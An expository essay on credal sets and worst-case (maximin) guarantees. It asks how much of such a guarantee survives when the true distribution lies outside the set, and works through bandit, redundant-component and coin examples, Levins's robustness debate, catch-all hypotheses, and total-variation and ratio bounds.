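# Misspecified credal sets: do worst-case guarantees survive when the true world lies outside the set?

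## Credal sets and what a worst-case guarantee says

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers use one when they don't know enough to justify a single distribution. For example, an engineer may know from tests that a valve fails in between one and five per cent of cycles, but have no grounds for preferring any figure in that range. To use a single distribution, she would have to pick one anyway. With a credal set, she can keep the whole range and calculate how a plan would perform under the least favourable figure. The result is a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every distribution in the set. It is harder to say how useful the guarantee is if the true distribution lies outside the set.

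A credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its own limit points, so in ordinary finite problems a worst member exists. It is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Adding these averages to a set doesn't change the worst case, because the expected value under an average of two distributions lies between the two original expected values. A set of distributions and its convex hull therefore have the same lower bounds, as Miranda notes in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*.

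The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued from the 1970s on that a rational person may decline to settle on one probability even when she is fully aware of her own beliefs. The statistician Peter Walley developed the fullest mathematical theory of the subject in his 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*.

Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which no probabilities are attached. Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment of 1961 separates it from ordinary risk. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, black or red, in a proportion that nobody has disclosed. Many people would rather bet on urn A whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can account for that, since it would have to be below one half to explain the first preference and above one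 half to explain the second. (The pattern is common in experiments but not universal, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) some later experiments suggest that it is rarer than people had thought.)

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave such choices a foundation in economic theory. In their model, a person with too little information to form one prior considers a set of priors and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose the prize is 100 dollars and utility is linear in money. A bet on black from urn A is then worth 50 dollars. If every proportion is possible in urn B, a bet on black from that urn is worth 0, and so is a bet on red.

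### Lower expectations and the maximin rule

That lowest value is the lower expectation. For a credal set $C$ and a payoff $f$ that depends on how things turn out,

$$\underline{E}_C[f] = \min_{P \in C} E_P[f],$$

where $E_P[f]$ is the ordinary expected value of $f$ under the distribution $P$. If $f$ pays 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the event's lower probability, which Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define in just this way, as a minimum over a credal set.

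The distribution that attains the minimum can change with the payoff. The worst case for the bet on black is an urn full of red balls, while for the bet on red it is an urn full of black ones. Each bet alone has a lower expectation of 0, but someone who holds both collects 100 dollars for certain. So lower expectations cannot, in general, be calculated by using the same pessimistic distribution for every payoff.

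The maximin rule is to choose the action whose lower expectation is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \underline{E}_C[f_a],$$

with $f_a$ the payoff of action $a$. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences obey a short list of axioms exactly when that person ranks options in this way for some closed convex set. Most of the axioms are standard. One that is not, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two options with the same constant payoff never reverses the preference between them. Another, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of the two below either, which leaves room for hedging of the kind that the two bets on urn B allow.

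Nobody has to accept those axioms, and Levi did not consider the maximin rule compulsory. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) considers two gambles and the option of abstaining. The first gamble wins 55 dollars if one hypothesis is true and loses 45 if its rival is true. The second reverses these payoffs. If the credal set includes every probability, each gamble has a lower expectation of −45, so the maximin rule recommends abstaining, for a certain 0. Yet abstaining is not the best of the three options under any distribution, because one of the two hypotheses must have a probability of at least one half, and the gamble on it then has an expected value of at least 5. Levi would use the lower expectation only to choose among options that are best under at least one distribution in the set. He reports that Walley also treats maximin as one optional criterion among several.

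The dispute is over whether a rational person must choose this way. It does not affect the mathematical guarantee that the maximin option's expected payoff is at least its lower expectation under every distribution in the set.

### Two arms

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. (Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning whose hypotheses may describe the environment only in part.) Each round, a player pulls one of a machine's two arms, and the arm pays 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability $p_1$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability $p_2$ between 0.4 and 0.8. Some mechanism sets both probabilities again before every round. The player does not know how it works, and it may work against the player, so past rounds don't help predict the next one.

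An arm that pays 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has an expected payoff of $p$. The lower expectations are therefore the bottom ends of the two intervals:

$$\underline{E}_C[\text{arm 1}] = \min_{0.3 \le p_1 \le 0.7} p_1 = 0.3, \qquad \underline{E}_C[\text{arm 2}] = \min_{0.4 \le p_2 \le 0.8} p_2 = 0.4.$$

The maximin rule selects arm 2, with a guaranteed mean of 0.4 per round. The guarantee applies to expected payoffs, so single runs can fall short of it. If the mechanism holds $p_2$ at 0.4, a player has about a 0.6 per cent chance of winning nothing in ten pulls of the arm.

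The guarantee also does not mean that arm 2 is better. The intervals overlap, and if the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, the player gives up an average of 0.3 per round by avoiding arm 1. This loss continues because a maximin player with this set never switches, however often arm 1 pays out. Aryal and colleagues defend this refusal to switch by arguing that an adversarial mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then cut its payoff once the player moves over. That is a good defence against such a mechanism, but if the mechanism does not respond to her choices, the player gives up reward for protection she does not need.

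A Bayesian player has to choose one distribution over the possible probabilities, and the intervals do not determine which. If she treats every pair in the allowed range as equally likely, she expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so she pulls arm 2, as the maximin player does. If she is certain that the pair is 0.7 and 0.4, she pulls arm 1, and if the truth is 0.3 and 0.8, she falls short of the better arm by 0.5 per round. The maximin player can fall short by at most 0.3. Aryal and colleagues plotted this advantage in simulated play, but against Bayesian players whose priors put all their weight on a corner of the allowed range, and they say that a uniform prior would also have picked arm 2. Their experiment is good evidence that a Bayesian's choice here depends on an extra assumption, but it is no evidence that maximin beats a sensible prior.

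### The proved part and the unproved part

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every world model in a stated set. Write $P^*$ for the true distribution. The certificate for the two arms is then

$$\text{if } P^* \in C, \text{ then } E_{P^*}[\text{arm 2}] \ge 0.4.$$

The proof takes one line, since the minimum of a collection of numbers is no larger than any number in it. Other certificates need far longer proofs, but they have the same conditional form, which is that if the true world is in the set, then the useful property holds.

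The mathematics proves the whole conditional, but not the inclusion premise that $P^*$ belongs to $C$. Support for that premise has to come from outside the proof, from measurements, a manufacturer's specification, physical theory or plain judgement. Every model relies on assumptions like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, in setting out Levi's view, describes a person who draws marbles from an urn to learn what colours it contains. She is uncertain about the proportions, but she takes for granted that she recognises the colours correctly and that the draws are independent, and her calculation tests neither assumption. The intervals in the two-arm game are also assumed, and no step of the proof tests whether arm 2 could pay with a probability of 0.2.

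Suppose arm 2 actually pays 0.2 on average, which puts the true probabilities outside the set. The conditional guarantee is still true because its premise is false, but the player averages only 0.2. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. This pair also lies outside the set, because 0.9 is above arm 1's interval, yet arm 2 pays well over 0.4. So when the true probabilities lie outside the set, the player loses her reason for expecting at least 0.4, though she may still get it. She could make the premise more likely to hold by extending arm 2's interval downward, but this would lower the guarantee, which falls to 0 if the interval extends to 0. The argument over where to draw the set's boundary starts from this trade-off.

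Not everyone who uses a credal set needs an inclusion premise. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, in its working-paper version (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), offers two readings of the set. It may consist of a person's own priors, in which case it describes how she chooses. Or it may consist of the possible true distributions in a statistical problem, the setting in which Abraham Wald had proposed his minimax criterion, which is the same rule stated in terms of losses. Miranda draws a similar distinction in Walley's theory. A lower expectation can be the highest price at which someone is disposed to buy a gamble, or it can reflect imperfect knowledge of one correct distribution in the set. A buying price can be foolish or inconsistent with other prices, but it doesn't imply that the true distribution is in the set. A certificate about how a machine will perform depends on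 the true distribution being in the set, so the second reading is the one that matters from here on.

### How a single model fails outside its class

Bayesian learning with ordinary, precise distributions also has an inclusion premise. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses about the environment, assigns them prior probabilities, and updates those probabilities as observations come in. Realizability is the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. If the prior also gives the true hypothesis a positive probability, however small, it has a grain of truth, and a classical theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then ensures that the learner's forecasts come to match what happens under the policy she is following. Without a grain of truth, the theorem does not apply and the outcome varies a good deal, as two coin sequences in Gelb (2025), *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*,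 illustrate.

The learner in Gelb's example assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely beforehand. Her forecast then follows Laplace's rule of succession. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips,

$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

For a real biased coin, the forecast converges to the bias. If the flips instead alternate between heads and tails, the truth is outside the class, because no biased coin does that, and the forecast settles at 1/2. The learner misses the pattern and assigns an even chance to flips that are in fact certain. Still, 1/2 is the correct long-run frequency and the best description in her class. It would work very well for pricing a bet on the number of heads in the next thousand flips.

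In the other sequence the runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven flips the learner has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, or about 0.67, but the next eight flips are tails. After fifteen flips she gives tails 11/17, about 0.65, and the next sixteen are heads. After thirty-one she gives heads 0.67 again, and the next thirty-two are tails. She favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of every run, so her stretches of error grow with the runs. More data cannot help her, because the frequency of heads keeps swinging between about one third and about two thirds, and there is no fixed bias to learn.

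A credal set can leave out the truth in the same way, and is then called misspecified. Suppose a more cautious learner replaces the prior with the set of all coins with a bias between 0.3 and 0.7, together with their mixtures. A bet that pays 1 on heads now has a lower expectation of 0.3 on every flip. Neither of Gelb's sequences comes from any member of this set, because the members are still coins. On the doubling sequence, the average payoff of someone who bets on heads from the first flip onwards never drops below one third, so she gets at least the guaranteed 0.3 over the long run. But someone who starts betting at the thirty-second flip, relying on the same guarantee, loses thirty-two times in a row.

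## The objection that a set only moves the error to its boundary

Someone who picks a single wrong distribution has made a modelling error, and so has someone whose credal set leaves out the true one. Critics of worst-case reasoning conclude that she has gained little by using a set. The point came up in the online discussion of the essays that introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. One reader asked why a learner should choose policies by their worst case at all, and anticipated the reply that she has no trustworthy average case to use instead. If there are possible hypotheses outside the considered space, the reader answered, "you don't have the worst case either". (Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's originators, replied that an infra-Bayesian learner spreads a prior over many partial hypotheses instead of relying on one set.)

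As an argument, the objection runs:

1. A worst-case guarantee covers only the members of the credal set.
2. The modellers who would otherwise have chosen a single distribution also draw the set's boundary, and they draw it from the same evidence.
3. Whatever these modellers have overlooked will therefore be missing from the set, as it would have been missing from the single distribution.
4. So the set only moves the error, from the choice of a distribution to the choice of a boundary.

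Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is true of most sets in practice. Even when a statistical procedure draws the boundary, a person has chosen the procedure and the data. The third premise is more doubtful, and so is the word "only" in the conclusion.

### A set assumes less than a single model

Take the engineer whose tests put a valve's failure rate between one and five per cent. If she settles on three per cent and the true rate is four, her model is wrong. If she keeps the whole interval, her inclusion premise is true. More generally, let $P_0$ be the distribution she would have chosen, $C$ a set that contains it, and $C'$ a larger set that contains all of $C$. Then

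$$P^* = P_0 \;\Rightarrow\; P^* \in C \;\Rightarrow\; P^* \in C'.$$

She must consider the true distribution at least as likely to be in $C$ as to be the one she picked, and at least as likely to be in $C'$ as in $C$. Enlarging a set therefore never makes the inclusion premise harder to satisfy, as long as the new set contains the old one. An interval from four to nine per cent is wider than one from one to five, but an engineer who switches to it drops every rate below four, and the true rate may be among them.

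The set also has an advantage over a Bayesian class of hypotheses with the same limits. Suppose a Bayesian player at the two-armed machine spreads her prior over all pairs of fixed probabilities inside the two intervals. She assumes that the intervals are right and that the probabilities stay the same from round to round, while the maximin player assumes only that the intervals are right. If a hidden mechanism changes the probabilities within those limits, the maximin player's set still contains the truth, but the Bayesian's class does not.

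A limit on what the arms pay defines the set, so the set contains every mechanism that stays within that limit, including ones that nobody imagined or that would seem strange to the player. The third premise is therefore too strong as it stands. The set excludes a mechanism the modellers overlooked only if that mechanism breaks one of the set's constraints. This would happen if nobody thought about wear, and arm 2 wore out with use until it broke the limit by paying with a probability of only 0.2.

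### What a wider set costs

Suppose a player who worries about wear widens both intervals by an amount $w$ at each end, stopping at 0 and 1 because these are probabilities. For $w$ up to 0.4, the guarantee from arm 2 becomes

$$\underline{E}_{C_w}[\text{arm 2}] = 0.4 - w.$$

| Widening $w$ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Guaranteed mean per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.3 |
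| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

With $w = 0.2$, the set includes the worn-out arm, and the player has a true guarantee half as large as before. With $w = 0.4$, each arm may pay with any probability. The inclusion premise can then hardly be false, but the player is guaranteed only a mean of at least 0, which she knew before any modelling because neither arm ever pays less than 0.

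Arm 2 has the higher lower expectation for every $w$ below 0.4, so she keeps pulling it and wins as much as she would have with the narrower set. Widening the set lowers only the payoff she can guarantee. This holds only because the machine offers no safer option. If it also had a button that always paid 0.25, a maximin player would abandon arm 2 as soon as $w$ passed 0.15. If arm 2 actually paid with a probability of 0.6, she would then win an average of 0.35 less per round than if she had kept pulling it.

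So the objection is right that safety at the boundary lowers the player's guarantee, and the maximin rule does not specify how much of the guarantee to give up. But it is an exaggeration to say that the error has merely moved. A player with a set can give up 0.1 of her guarantee and be covered if arm 2 pays up to 0.1 less than she thought, which someone with a single distribution cannot do.

### A set of possible sets

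She might try to avoid choosing a width by treating it as one more unknown. Suppose she is sure that some width between 0 and 0.2 is enough, but not which. She could place a second set over the candidates and take the worst case over that as well. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the family of candidate sets, then

$$\min_{C \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{P \in C} E_P[f] \;=\; \min_{P \in \bigcup \mathcal{C}} E_P[f],$$

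because the worst member of the worst set is also the worst member of all the sets pooled together. The candidates here are nested, so the pool is just the widest of them, and the guarantee is 0.2. She could have written down that set at the start. Her new inclusion premise is that at least one candidate contains the truth, and it fails if the arm has worn down to 0.1. A third set, placed over possible families, would collapse into a single set in the same way and leave her with the same question about its edge.

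She could avoid this collapse by putting a probability distribution over the widths, but that brings back the kind of assumption she adopted the credal set to escape. If she treats all widths from 0 to 0.2 as equally likely, the guarantees average 0.3. She has no evidence for the equal weights, and she cannot rely on 0.3 as a worst case because the arm may yield only 0.2.

### Assumptions that every member shares

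An assumption shared by every member of the set is harder to notice and question than the ends of an interval, and it can matter far more than the interval's width.

Suppose a machine has two redundant parts and stops only if both fail. Tests put each part's chance of failing during a mission between 0.001 and 0.01. Write $A$ and $B$ for the two failures. If the engineer considers only distributions in which the failures are independent, then

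$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B) \le 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001.$$

(The failures need not be independent in an average of two such distributions, but adding averages leaves the worst case at 0.0001.) If she keeps the intervals and drops independence, she can say only that a double failure is no more likely than the failure of either part:

$$P(A \cap B) \le \min\{P(A), P(B)\} \le 0.01.$$

The parts reach this bound of 0.01 if each fails in one mission in a hundred and they always fail together. The bound is a hundred times higher than the first, although both intervals are unchanged. To reach 0.01 by widening the intervals while still assuming independence, she would have to allow each part a failure probability of 0.1, ten times the upper limit from the tests.

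An ordinary fault can produce a gap of this kind. Suppose both parts share a power supply that fails in 0.5 per cent of missions, stopping both. In the other missions, each part fails independently with a probability of 0.005. Each part then has a total failure rate of just under 0.01, which is inside its interval. But both fail in about 0.5 per cent of missions, around fifty times the certified maximum. No number of tests on one part at a time would reveal this, because each part alone fails about as often as the engineer expects.

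This example supports the objection better than any argument about width. If an engineer fears that she has been overconfident and doubles both upper limits, the bound under independence rises to 0.0004, which is still far below the true rate. But the example also supports the reply to the third premise. The set without independence covers the shared power supply whether or not she thought of it, because the supply doesn't push either part outside its interval. She needs to recognise that she has no evidence for independence, which she can do without knowing what would violate it, but dropping the assumption gives her a much weaker bound.

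### Levins and the robust theorem

Population biologists faced a version of this problem with models they knew were false. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating one question with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If all the models gave a similar result, he called it a robust theorem, and he summed up the method by writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". A worst-case guarantee resembles a robust theorem because it holds in every model under consideration.

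Levins's main example is the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, that is, they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from three models. The first has two distinct environments, and every type of organism has a tolerance curve of the same shape, centred on a different condition. The second has a continuum of environments and a fixed total of fitness to distribute among them. When the environment varies over time, the best distribution gives each condition fitness in proportion to how often it occurs, so a more variable environment produces a flatter and wider curve. In both models Levins looked for the optimum and ignored genetics, so he added a third, with a single gene in two variants, to check whether the rules of inheritance would change the result.

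He also gave an example of agreement that should not persuade anyone. In the standard logistic equation, a population of size $x$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K},$$

where $r$ is its intrinsic rate of increase and $K$ is the number that the environment can support. From this equation one can derive that a high $r$ leads to a smaller average population. Egbert Leigh had obtained the same result in 1965 from a system of many predators and prey that contains no $K$ at all, which looks like independent support. Levins traced both results to one feature. A high $r$ speeds up growth when the population is small, but it also speeds up the crash when the population is too large, and nobody had intended the second effect when they defined $r$. He noted that a term $-px$ for additional predation can reverse the conclusion. Setting the growth rate to zero shows why: the population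 now settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$. The two models had agreed because they shared an assumption, much as two redundant parts can fail together because they share a power supply.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, attacked the method on logical grounds. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, restates their argument. If one of the models is known to be true and every model implies a result $R$, then $R$ is true. If all the models are known to be false, or if nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement does not prove $R$. The boundary objection is the same argument applied to credal sets. The modeller has proved a guarantee that holds if the truth is in her set, but she doesn't know whether it is.

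Levins answered that they had misdescribed the structure of the argument, because a useful model is partly true and partly false. Let $S$ be the core that all the models share, and let $V_1, V_2, \ldots$ be the parts that vary. If $S$ together with each $V_i$ implies $R$, then

$$S \wedge (V_1 \vee V_2 \vee \cdots) \Rightarrow R.$$

$S$ alone implies $R$ if the varying parts exhaust the admissible alternatives. Levins held that even when they don't, a wider range of varying parts gives more confidence that $S$ usually implies $R$.

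For the redundant parts, $S$ is independence, each $V_i$ is a pair of failure rates, and $R$ is the bound of 0.0001. A credal set does better here than a handful of biological models, because the calculation covers every pair of rates in the intervals and not a sample of three. If the intervals are right, the calculation proves that independence implies the bound, but it provides no support for independence itself. Levins accepted the corresponding point about his own method, writing that the conclusion has strong support only if there is also confidence in the shared core. He held that observation should guide the choice of the core and test its predictions. His reply is a good defence of comparing models, but it does not answer the objection when the doubt is about the core.

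Under the standard in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, high confidence in a robust theorem requires showing that the result doesn't depend on any false assumption in the family of models. If the two parts share a power supply, the bound of 0.0001 doesn't meet this standard because it assumes that the parts fail independently, an assumption the bound of 0.01 doesn't need.

Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, defends a more modest benefit. He argues that a modeller may become more confident that the core is responsible for a result when she can derive it without some other assumption that had seemed necessary. For example, Lotka and Volterra derived that a poison which kills predators and prey in proportion leaves more prey and fewer predators. Their model assumed that prey could not take cover, and later modellers obtained the same result without that assumption.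 Lehtinen adds that the gain in confidence is negligible if modellers already expected the assumption to be irrelevant. He also reports McLoone, Orzack and Sober's 2025 objection that a derivation establishes a logical truth, and that in standard probability theory learning a logical truth cannot raise the probability of anything. He answers that real modellers do not know all the consequences of their assumptions in advance, so a derivation can teach them something. But he classes this as non-empirical confirmation, and holds that it needs evidence from elsewhere before it supports a claim about the world. Similarly, a worst-case calculation may well surprise the engineer by showing how much her bound depends on independence, but it is not evidence about her machine.

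### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

An engineer can at least list assumptions such as independence and question each one. Philosophers of science have worried more about possibilities that nobody would think to list. Stanford (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, argues that the most significant challenge to scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, comes from our inability to consider all the serious alternatives to a hypothesis when we test it. This is usually called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who never considered general relativity.

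A physicist in 1850 could have built a credal set from every Newtonian model of the solar system, with wide ranges for the masses and any number of undiscovered planets. The set would not have included general relativity, however wide the ranges were. If she had claimed only that Mercury would appear within one degree of its Newtonian position the following year, her claim would hold under general relativity too, because the two theories' predictions differ by far less than a degree over a year. Unconceived alternatives are therefore a greater threat to a set built from theories than to one that only limits an observable quantity. But the second kind of set implies much less, and a limit on Mercury's position doesn't help predict anything else.

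If a Bayesian learner's probabilities for the known hypotheses add up to one, she has none left for a new hypothesis, and no evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed that inference should be relative to the hypotheses that people have seriously put forward, and he added a catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. When someone proposes a new theory, its prior probability can come from the catch-all.

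De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, examines the formal versions of this idea that Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn worked out. In their "vocal" version the catch-all has an indefinite prior $\tau$ and gives the evidence $E$ an indefinite probability $x(E)$. A known hypothesis $H_i$ then has the posterior probability

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,H_i(E)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,H_j(E) + \tau\, x(E)},$$

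where $H_i(E)$ is the probability that $H_i$ gives to the evidence. Nobody can calculate the last term, because the catch-all does not predict anything in particular. Suppose there is one known hypothesis with a prior of 0.9, it gives the evidence a probability of 0.1, and the catch-all has the remaining 0.1 of the prior. If $x(E)$ is 0, the known hypothesis ends up with a probability of 1. If $x(E)$ is 1, it ends up with 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. The evidence may have made it certain or roughly halved its probability, depending on a number that no one has grounds for choosing.

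De Heide adds that an indefinite prior may not even limit how much probability a new hypothesis can receive. Romanovskiy argues against giving the catch-all any definite prior or likelihood. He prefers Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal to the others that include a catch-all, but finds no good argument that a rational person must always include one.

Adding a catch-all to a credal set has the same problem. If the catch-all can contain any distribution and carry any weight, the set contains every distribution and the guarantee for arm 2 is 0. If the player caps the catch-all's weight at five per cent, the guarantee is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, but this depends on the cap being high enough, which makes the cap the set's new boundary.

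Wenmackers and Romeijn's "silent" version drops the catch-all from the calculation and makes every probability conditional on the current list of hypotheses. A certificate is conditional in the same way. When a new hypothesis arrives, the learner gives it a probability $p$ and multiplies the other probabilities by $1 - p$. This is easy to apply and, as de Heide remarks, closer to what statisticians do, since they seldom commit to a model being true.

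But an open-minded learner, which can add new hypotheses, loses the guarantee of convergence that a learner with a fixed list has when the list includes the truth. De Heide shows that the guarantee fails even after someone has proposed the truth, because new overfitted hypotheses can keep leading the learner away from it. Suppose that after ten flips of a fair coin, someone proposes that the coin was certain to produce exactly those ten results, followed by an arbitrary sequence. This hypothesis gives the past flips a probability of 1, while the true hypothesis gives them 1/1,024. A learner who rewards that fit will favour the new hypothesis until its predictions fail, and by then someone may have proposed another.

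Her remedy is a "forward-looking" version, which limits the priors of new hypotheses and treats each one as if it had assigned the old evidence the same probability the learner did at the time. A new hypothesis can then gain probability only by predicting evidence that arrives after it is proposed. This restores a form of the convergence guarantee, but only for hypotheses that someone eventually proposes. An engineer who learns about the shared power supply from a double failure can redraw her set before the next mission, but she had already certified the failed mission's risk as at most 0.0001.

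## How much of the guarantee is lost outside the set

A true distribution outside the set may lie only just outside it, and then the guarantee fails by only a little. The usual measure of how far outside is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

For an arm that pays 1 or 0, the distance between two distributions is the difference between their probabilities of paying. The distance $d$ from the true distribution to a credal set is its distance to the nearest member. If arm 2 really pays with a probability of 0.35, the nearest rate in its interval is 0.4, so $d = 0.05$. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) compares whole credal sets, using the two members that lie farthest apart. Using the farthest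 member here would be far too pessimistic, since the farthest rate is 0.8, which is 0.45 away.

Take a reward $f$ between 0 and 1. Its expected value is the average, over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the reward exceeds $t$:

$$E_P[f] = \int_0^1 P(f > t)\, dt.$$

Replacing one distribution with another at distance $d$ changes each of these probabilities by at most $d$, so it changes their average by at most $d$. If $Q$ is the member nearest to the true distribution, then

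$$E_{P^*}[f] \;\ge\; E_Q[f] - d \;\ge\; \underline{E}_C[f] - d.$$

The last step holds because $Q$ belongs to the set. Textbooks often give a bound that looks looser. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), for example, bounds the difference in expected values by twice the distance times the largest absolute value of the payoff. Subtracting 1/2 from the reward first leaves a payoff of at most 1/2 in absolute value, so the two versions agree.

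If arm 2 pays with probability 0.35, the bound is 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, which is exactly what the arm pays on average. The bound is less informative if the arm pays with probability 0.9. That rate is 0.1 outside the interval, so the bound is only 0.3, because it depends on the size of the error and not on its direction.

For a payoff that ranges over an interval of length $L$, the loss can be as large as $Ld$. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) derives the exact worst case over all distributions within distance $d$ of an estimate. In that worst case, probability moves from the best outcomes to the worst one. The loss equals $Ld$ if the best outcome has probability at least $d$, and is smaller otherwise.

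### Rare harms

For harms, the same bound means that the true probability is at most the certified probability plus $d$. Suppose an engineer has certified that a catastrophe has a probability of at most 0.000001 per mission, and the true distribution is within 0.001 of her set. All she can then conclude is that

$$P^*(\text{catastrophe}) \le 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001.$$

She must now allow for about a thousand catastrophes in a million missions, instead of at most one. Almost all of the increase comes from $d$. Even if she had certified a probability of exactly zero, the bound would still be 0.001. To stay within twice the certified figure, she would need a $d$ of at most 0.000001, which means knowing the whole distribution to within one part in a million.

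The machine with two redundant parts shows that a realistic system can come close to the bound. In 99.5 per cent of missions the shared power supply works, and the parts then fail independently at rates inside their intervals. The true distribution is therefore within 0.005 of the set. The bound on the probability of a double failure is 0.0001 + 0.005 = 0.0051, and the true probability is about 0.0050.

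### Bounding the ratio instead

A different way to limit the error is to assume that some member $P$ of the set satisfies

$$P^*(A) \le K\,P(A) \quad \text{for every event } A.$$

The true probability of any event is then at most $K$ times its probability under that member. If $K$ is 2, a harm certified to have a probability of at most 0.000001 has a true probability of at most 0.000002. This density-ratio bound has a precedent in the pari-mutuel model, which comes from betting on horse races. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) defines the model by starting from a distribution $P_0$ and giving an event $A$ the lower probability $\max\{(1+\delta)P_0(A) - \delta,\ 0\}$. Applying the formula to the complement of $A$ shows that the probability of $A$ is at most $(1+\delta)P_0(A)$, so $K$ is $1+\delta$.

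The ratio bound does badly where harms are common:

| Certified probability of harm | Within distance 0.001 | Within ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.301 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001001 | 0.000002 |

For a reward between 0 and 1, the ratio applies to the shortfall from 1, which gives

$$E_{P^*}[f] \ge 1 - K\,(1 - \underline{E}_C[f]).$$

Arm 2 has an expected shortfall of at most 0.6. A rate of 0.35 gives $K = 0.65/0.6 \approx 1.08$, and the formula correctly returns 0.35. With $K = 2$ it returns −0.2, which is a useless lower bound because the arm's reward is never negative.

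The ratio bound has a worse problem when every member gives a probability of zero to something that can happen. Suppose the machine can catch fire, but no distribution in the set includes fires. No finite $K$ is large enough, because multiplying zero by $K$ still gives zero. The total variation bound still works, since a fire with a probability of 0.001 may add only 0.001 to the distance. Even when $K$ is finite, an engineer can easily guess it too low. The shared power supply makes a double failure about fifty times as likely as any member allows, so if she had assumed a $K$ of 10, her corrected figure of 0.001 would have been a fifth of the true probability.

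She could combine the two bounds by assuming that the ratio holds except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, where anything may happen. A harm certified to have probability at most $p$ then has probability at most $Kp + \varepsilon$. When $K = 1$, this is essentially the contamination model of robust statistics, for which Chau and colleagues give the lower probability of any event $A$ short of certainty as $(1-\varepsilon)P(A)$. But an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 raises the bound on the catastrophe's probability back to about 0.001. A certificate for a one-in-a-million harm can survive misspecification only if unmodelled events that could cause the harm are about equally rare.

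### Small errors over many steps

A plan that runs for a long time gives small errors the chance to add up. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the true distribution of the next outcome is within 0.0001 of the one in the model. One can then simulate the model and the world side by side so that they differ at any given step with a probability of at most 0.0001. Over 10,000 steps, the probability that the two histories never differ is at least

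$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37,$$

so the distance between the two distributions over whole histories may be as large as about 0.63. If an engineer had certified a 99 per cent chance of completing all 10,000 steps, the basic bound would reduce this to about 36 per cent.

The distance can be that large, but it need not be. Suppose the model contains a fair coin, and the real coin lands heads with probability 0.5001. Over 10,000 flips, the expected number of heads differs by one, while chance alone typically moves the count by about fifty, so the two distributions over histories are only about 0.008 apart. Now suppose the model contains a machine that never breaks, and the real one has a 0.0001 chance of breaking at each step. The per-step distance is the same, but the real machine breaks within 10,000 steps with probability 0.63, so the distributions over histories are about 0.63 apart.

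Kontorovich (2024) proved in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that any estimate from per-step distances alone must leave such a gap, of order $\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ steps in the worst case. When the steps are independent, the distance over the whole history is at most the sum of the per-step distances and at least a constant times the square root of the sum of their squares. Here the sum is 1 and the square root is 0.01. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) still gives Kontorovich's bounds as the best available. To get a tighter estimate, an engineer needs to know what kind of error she has made, since a slightly wrong frequency is much less serious than a missing kind of event.

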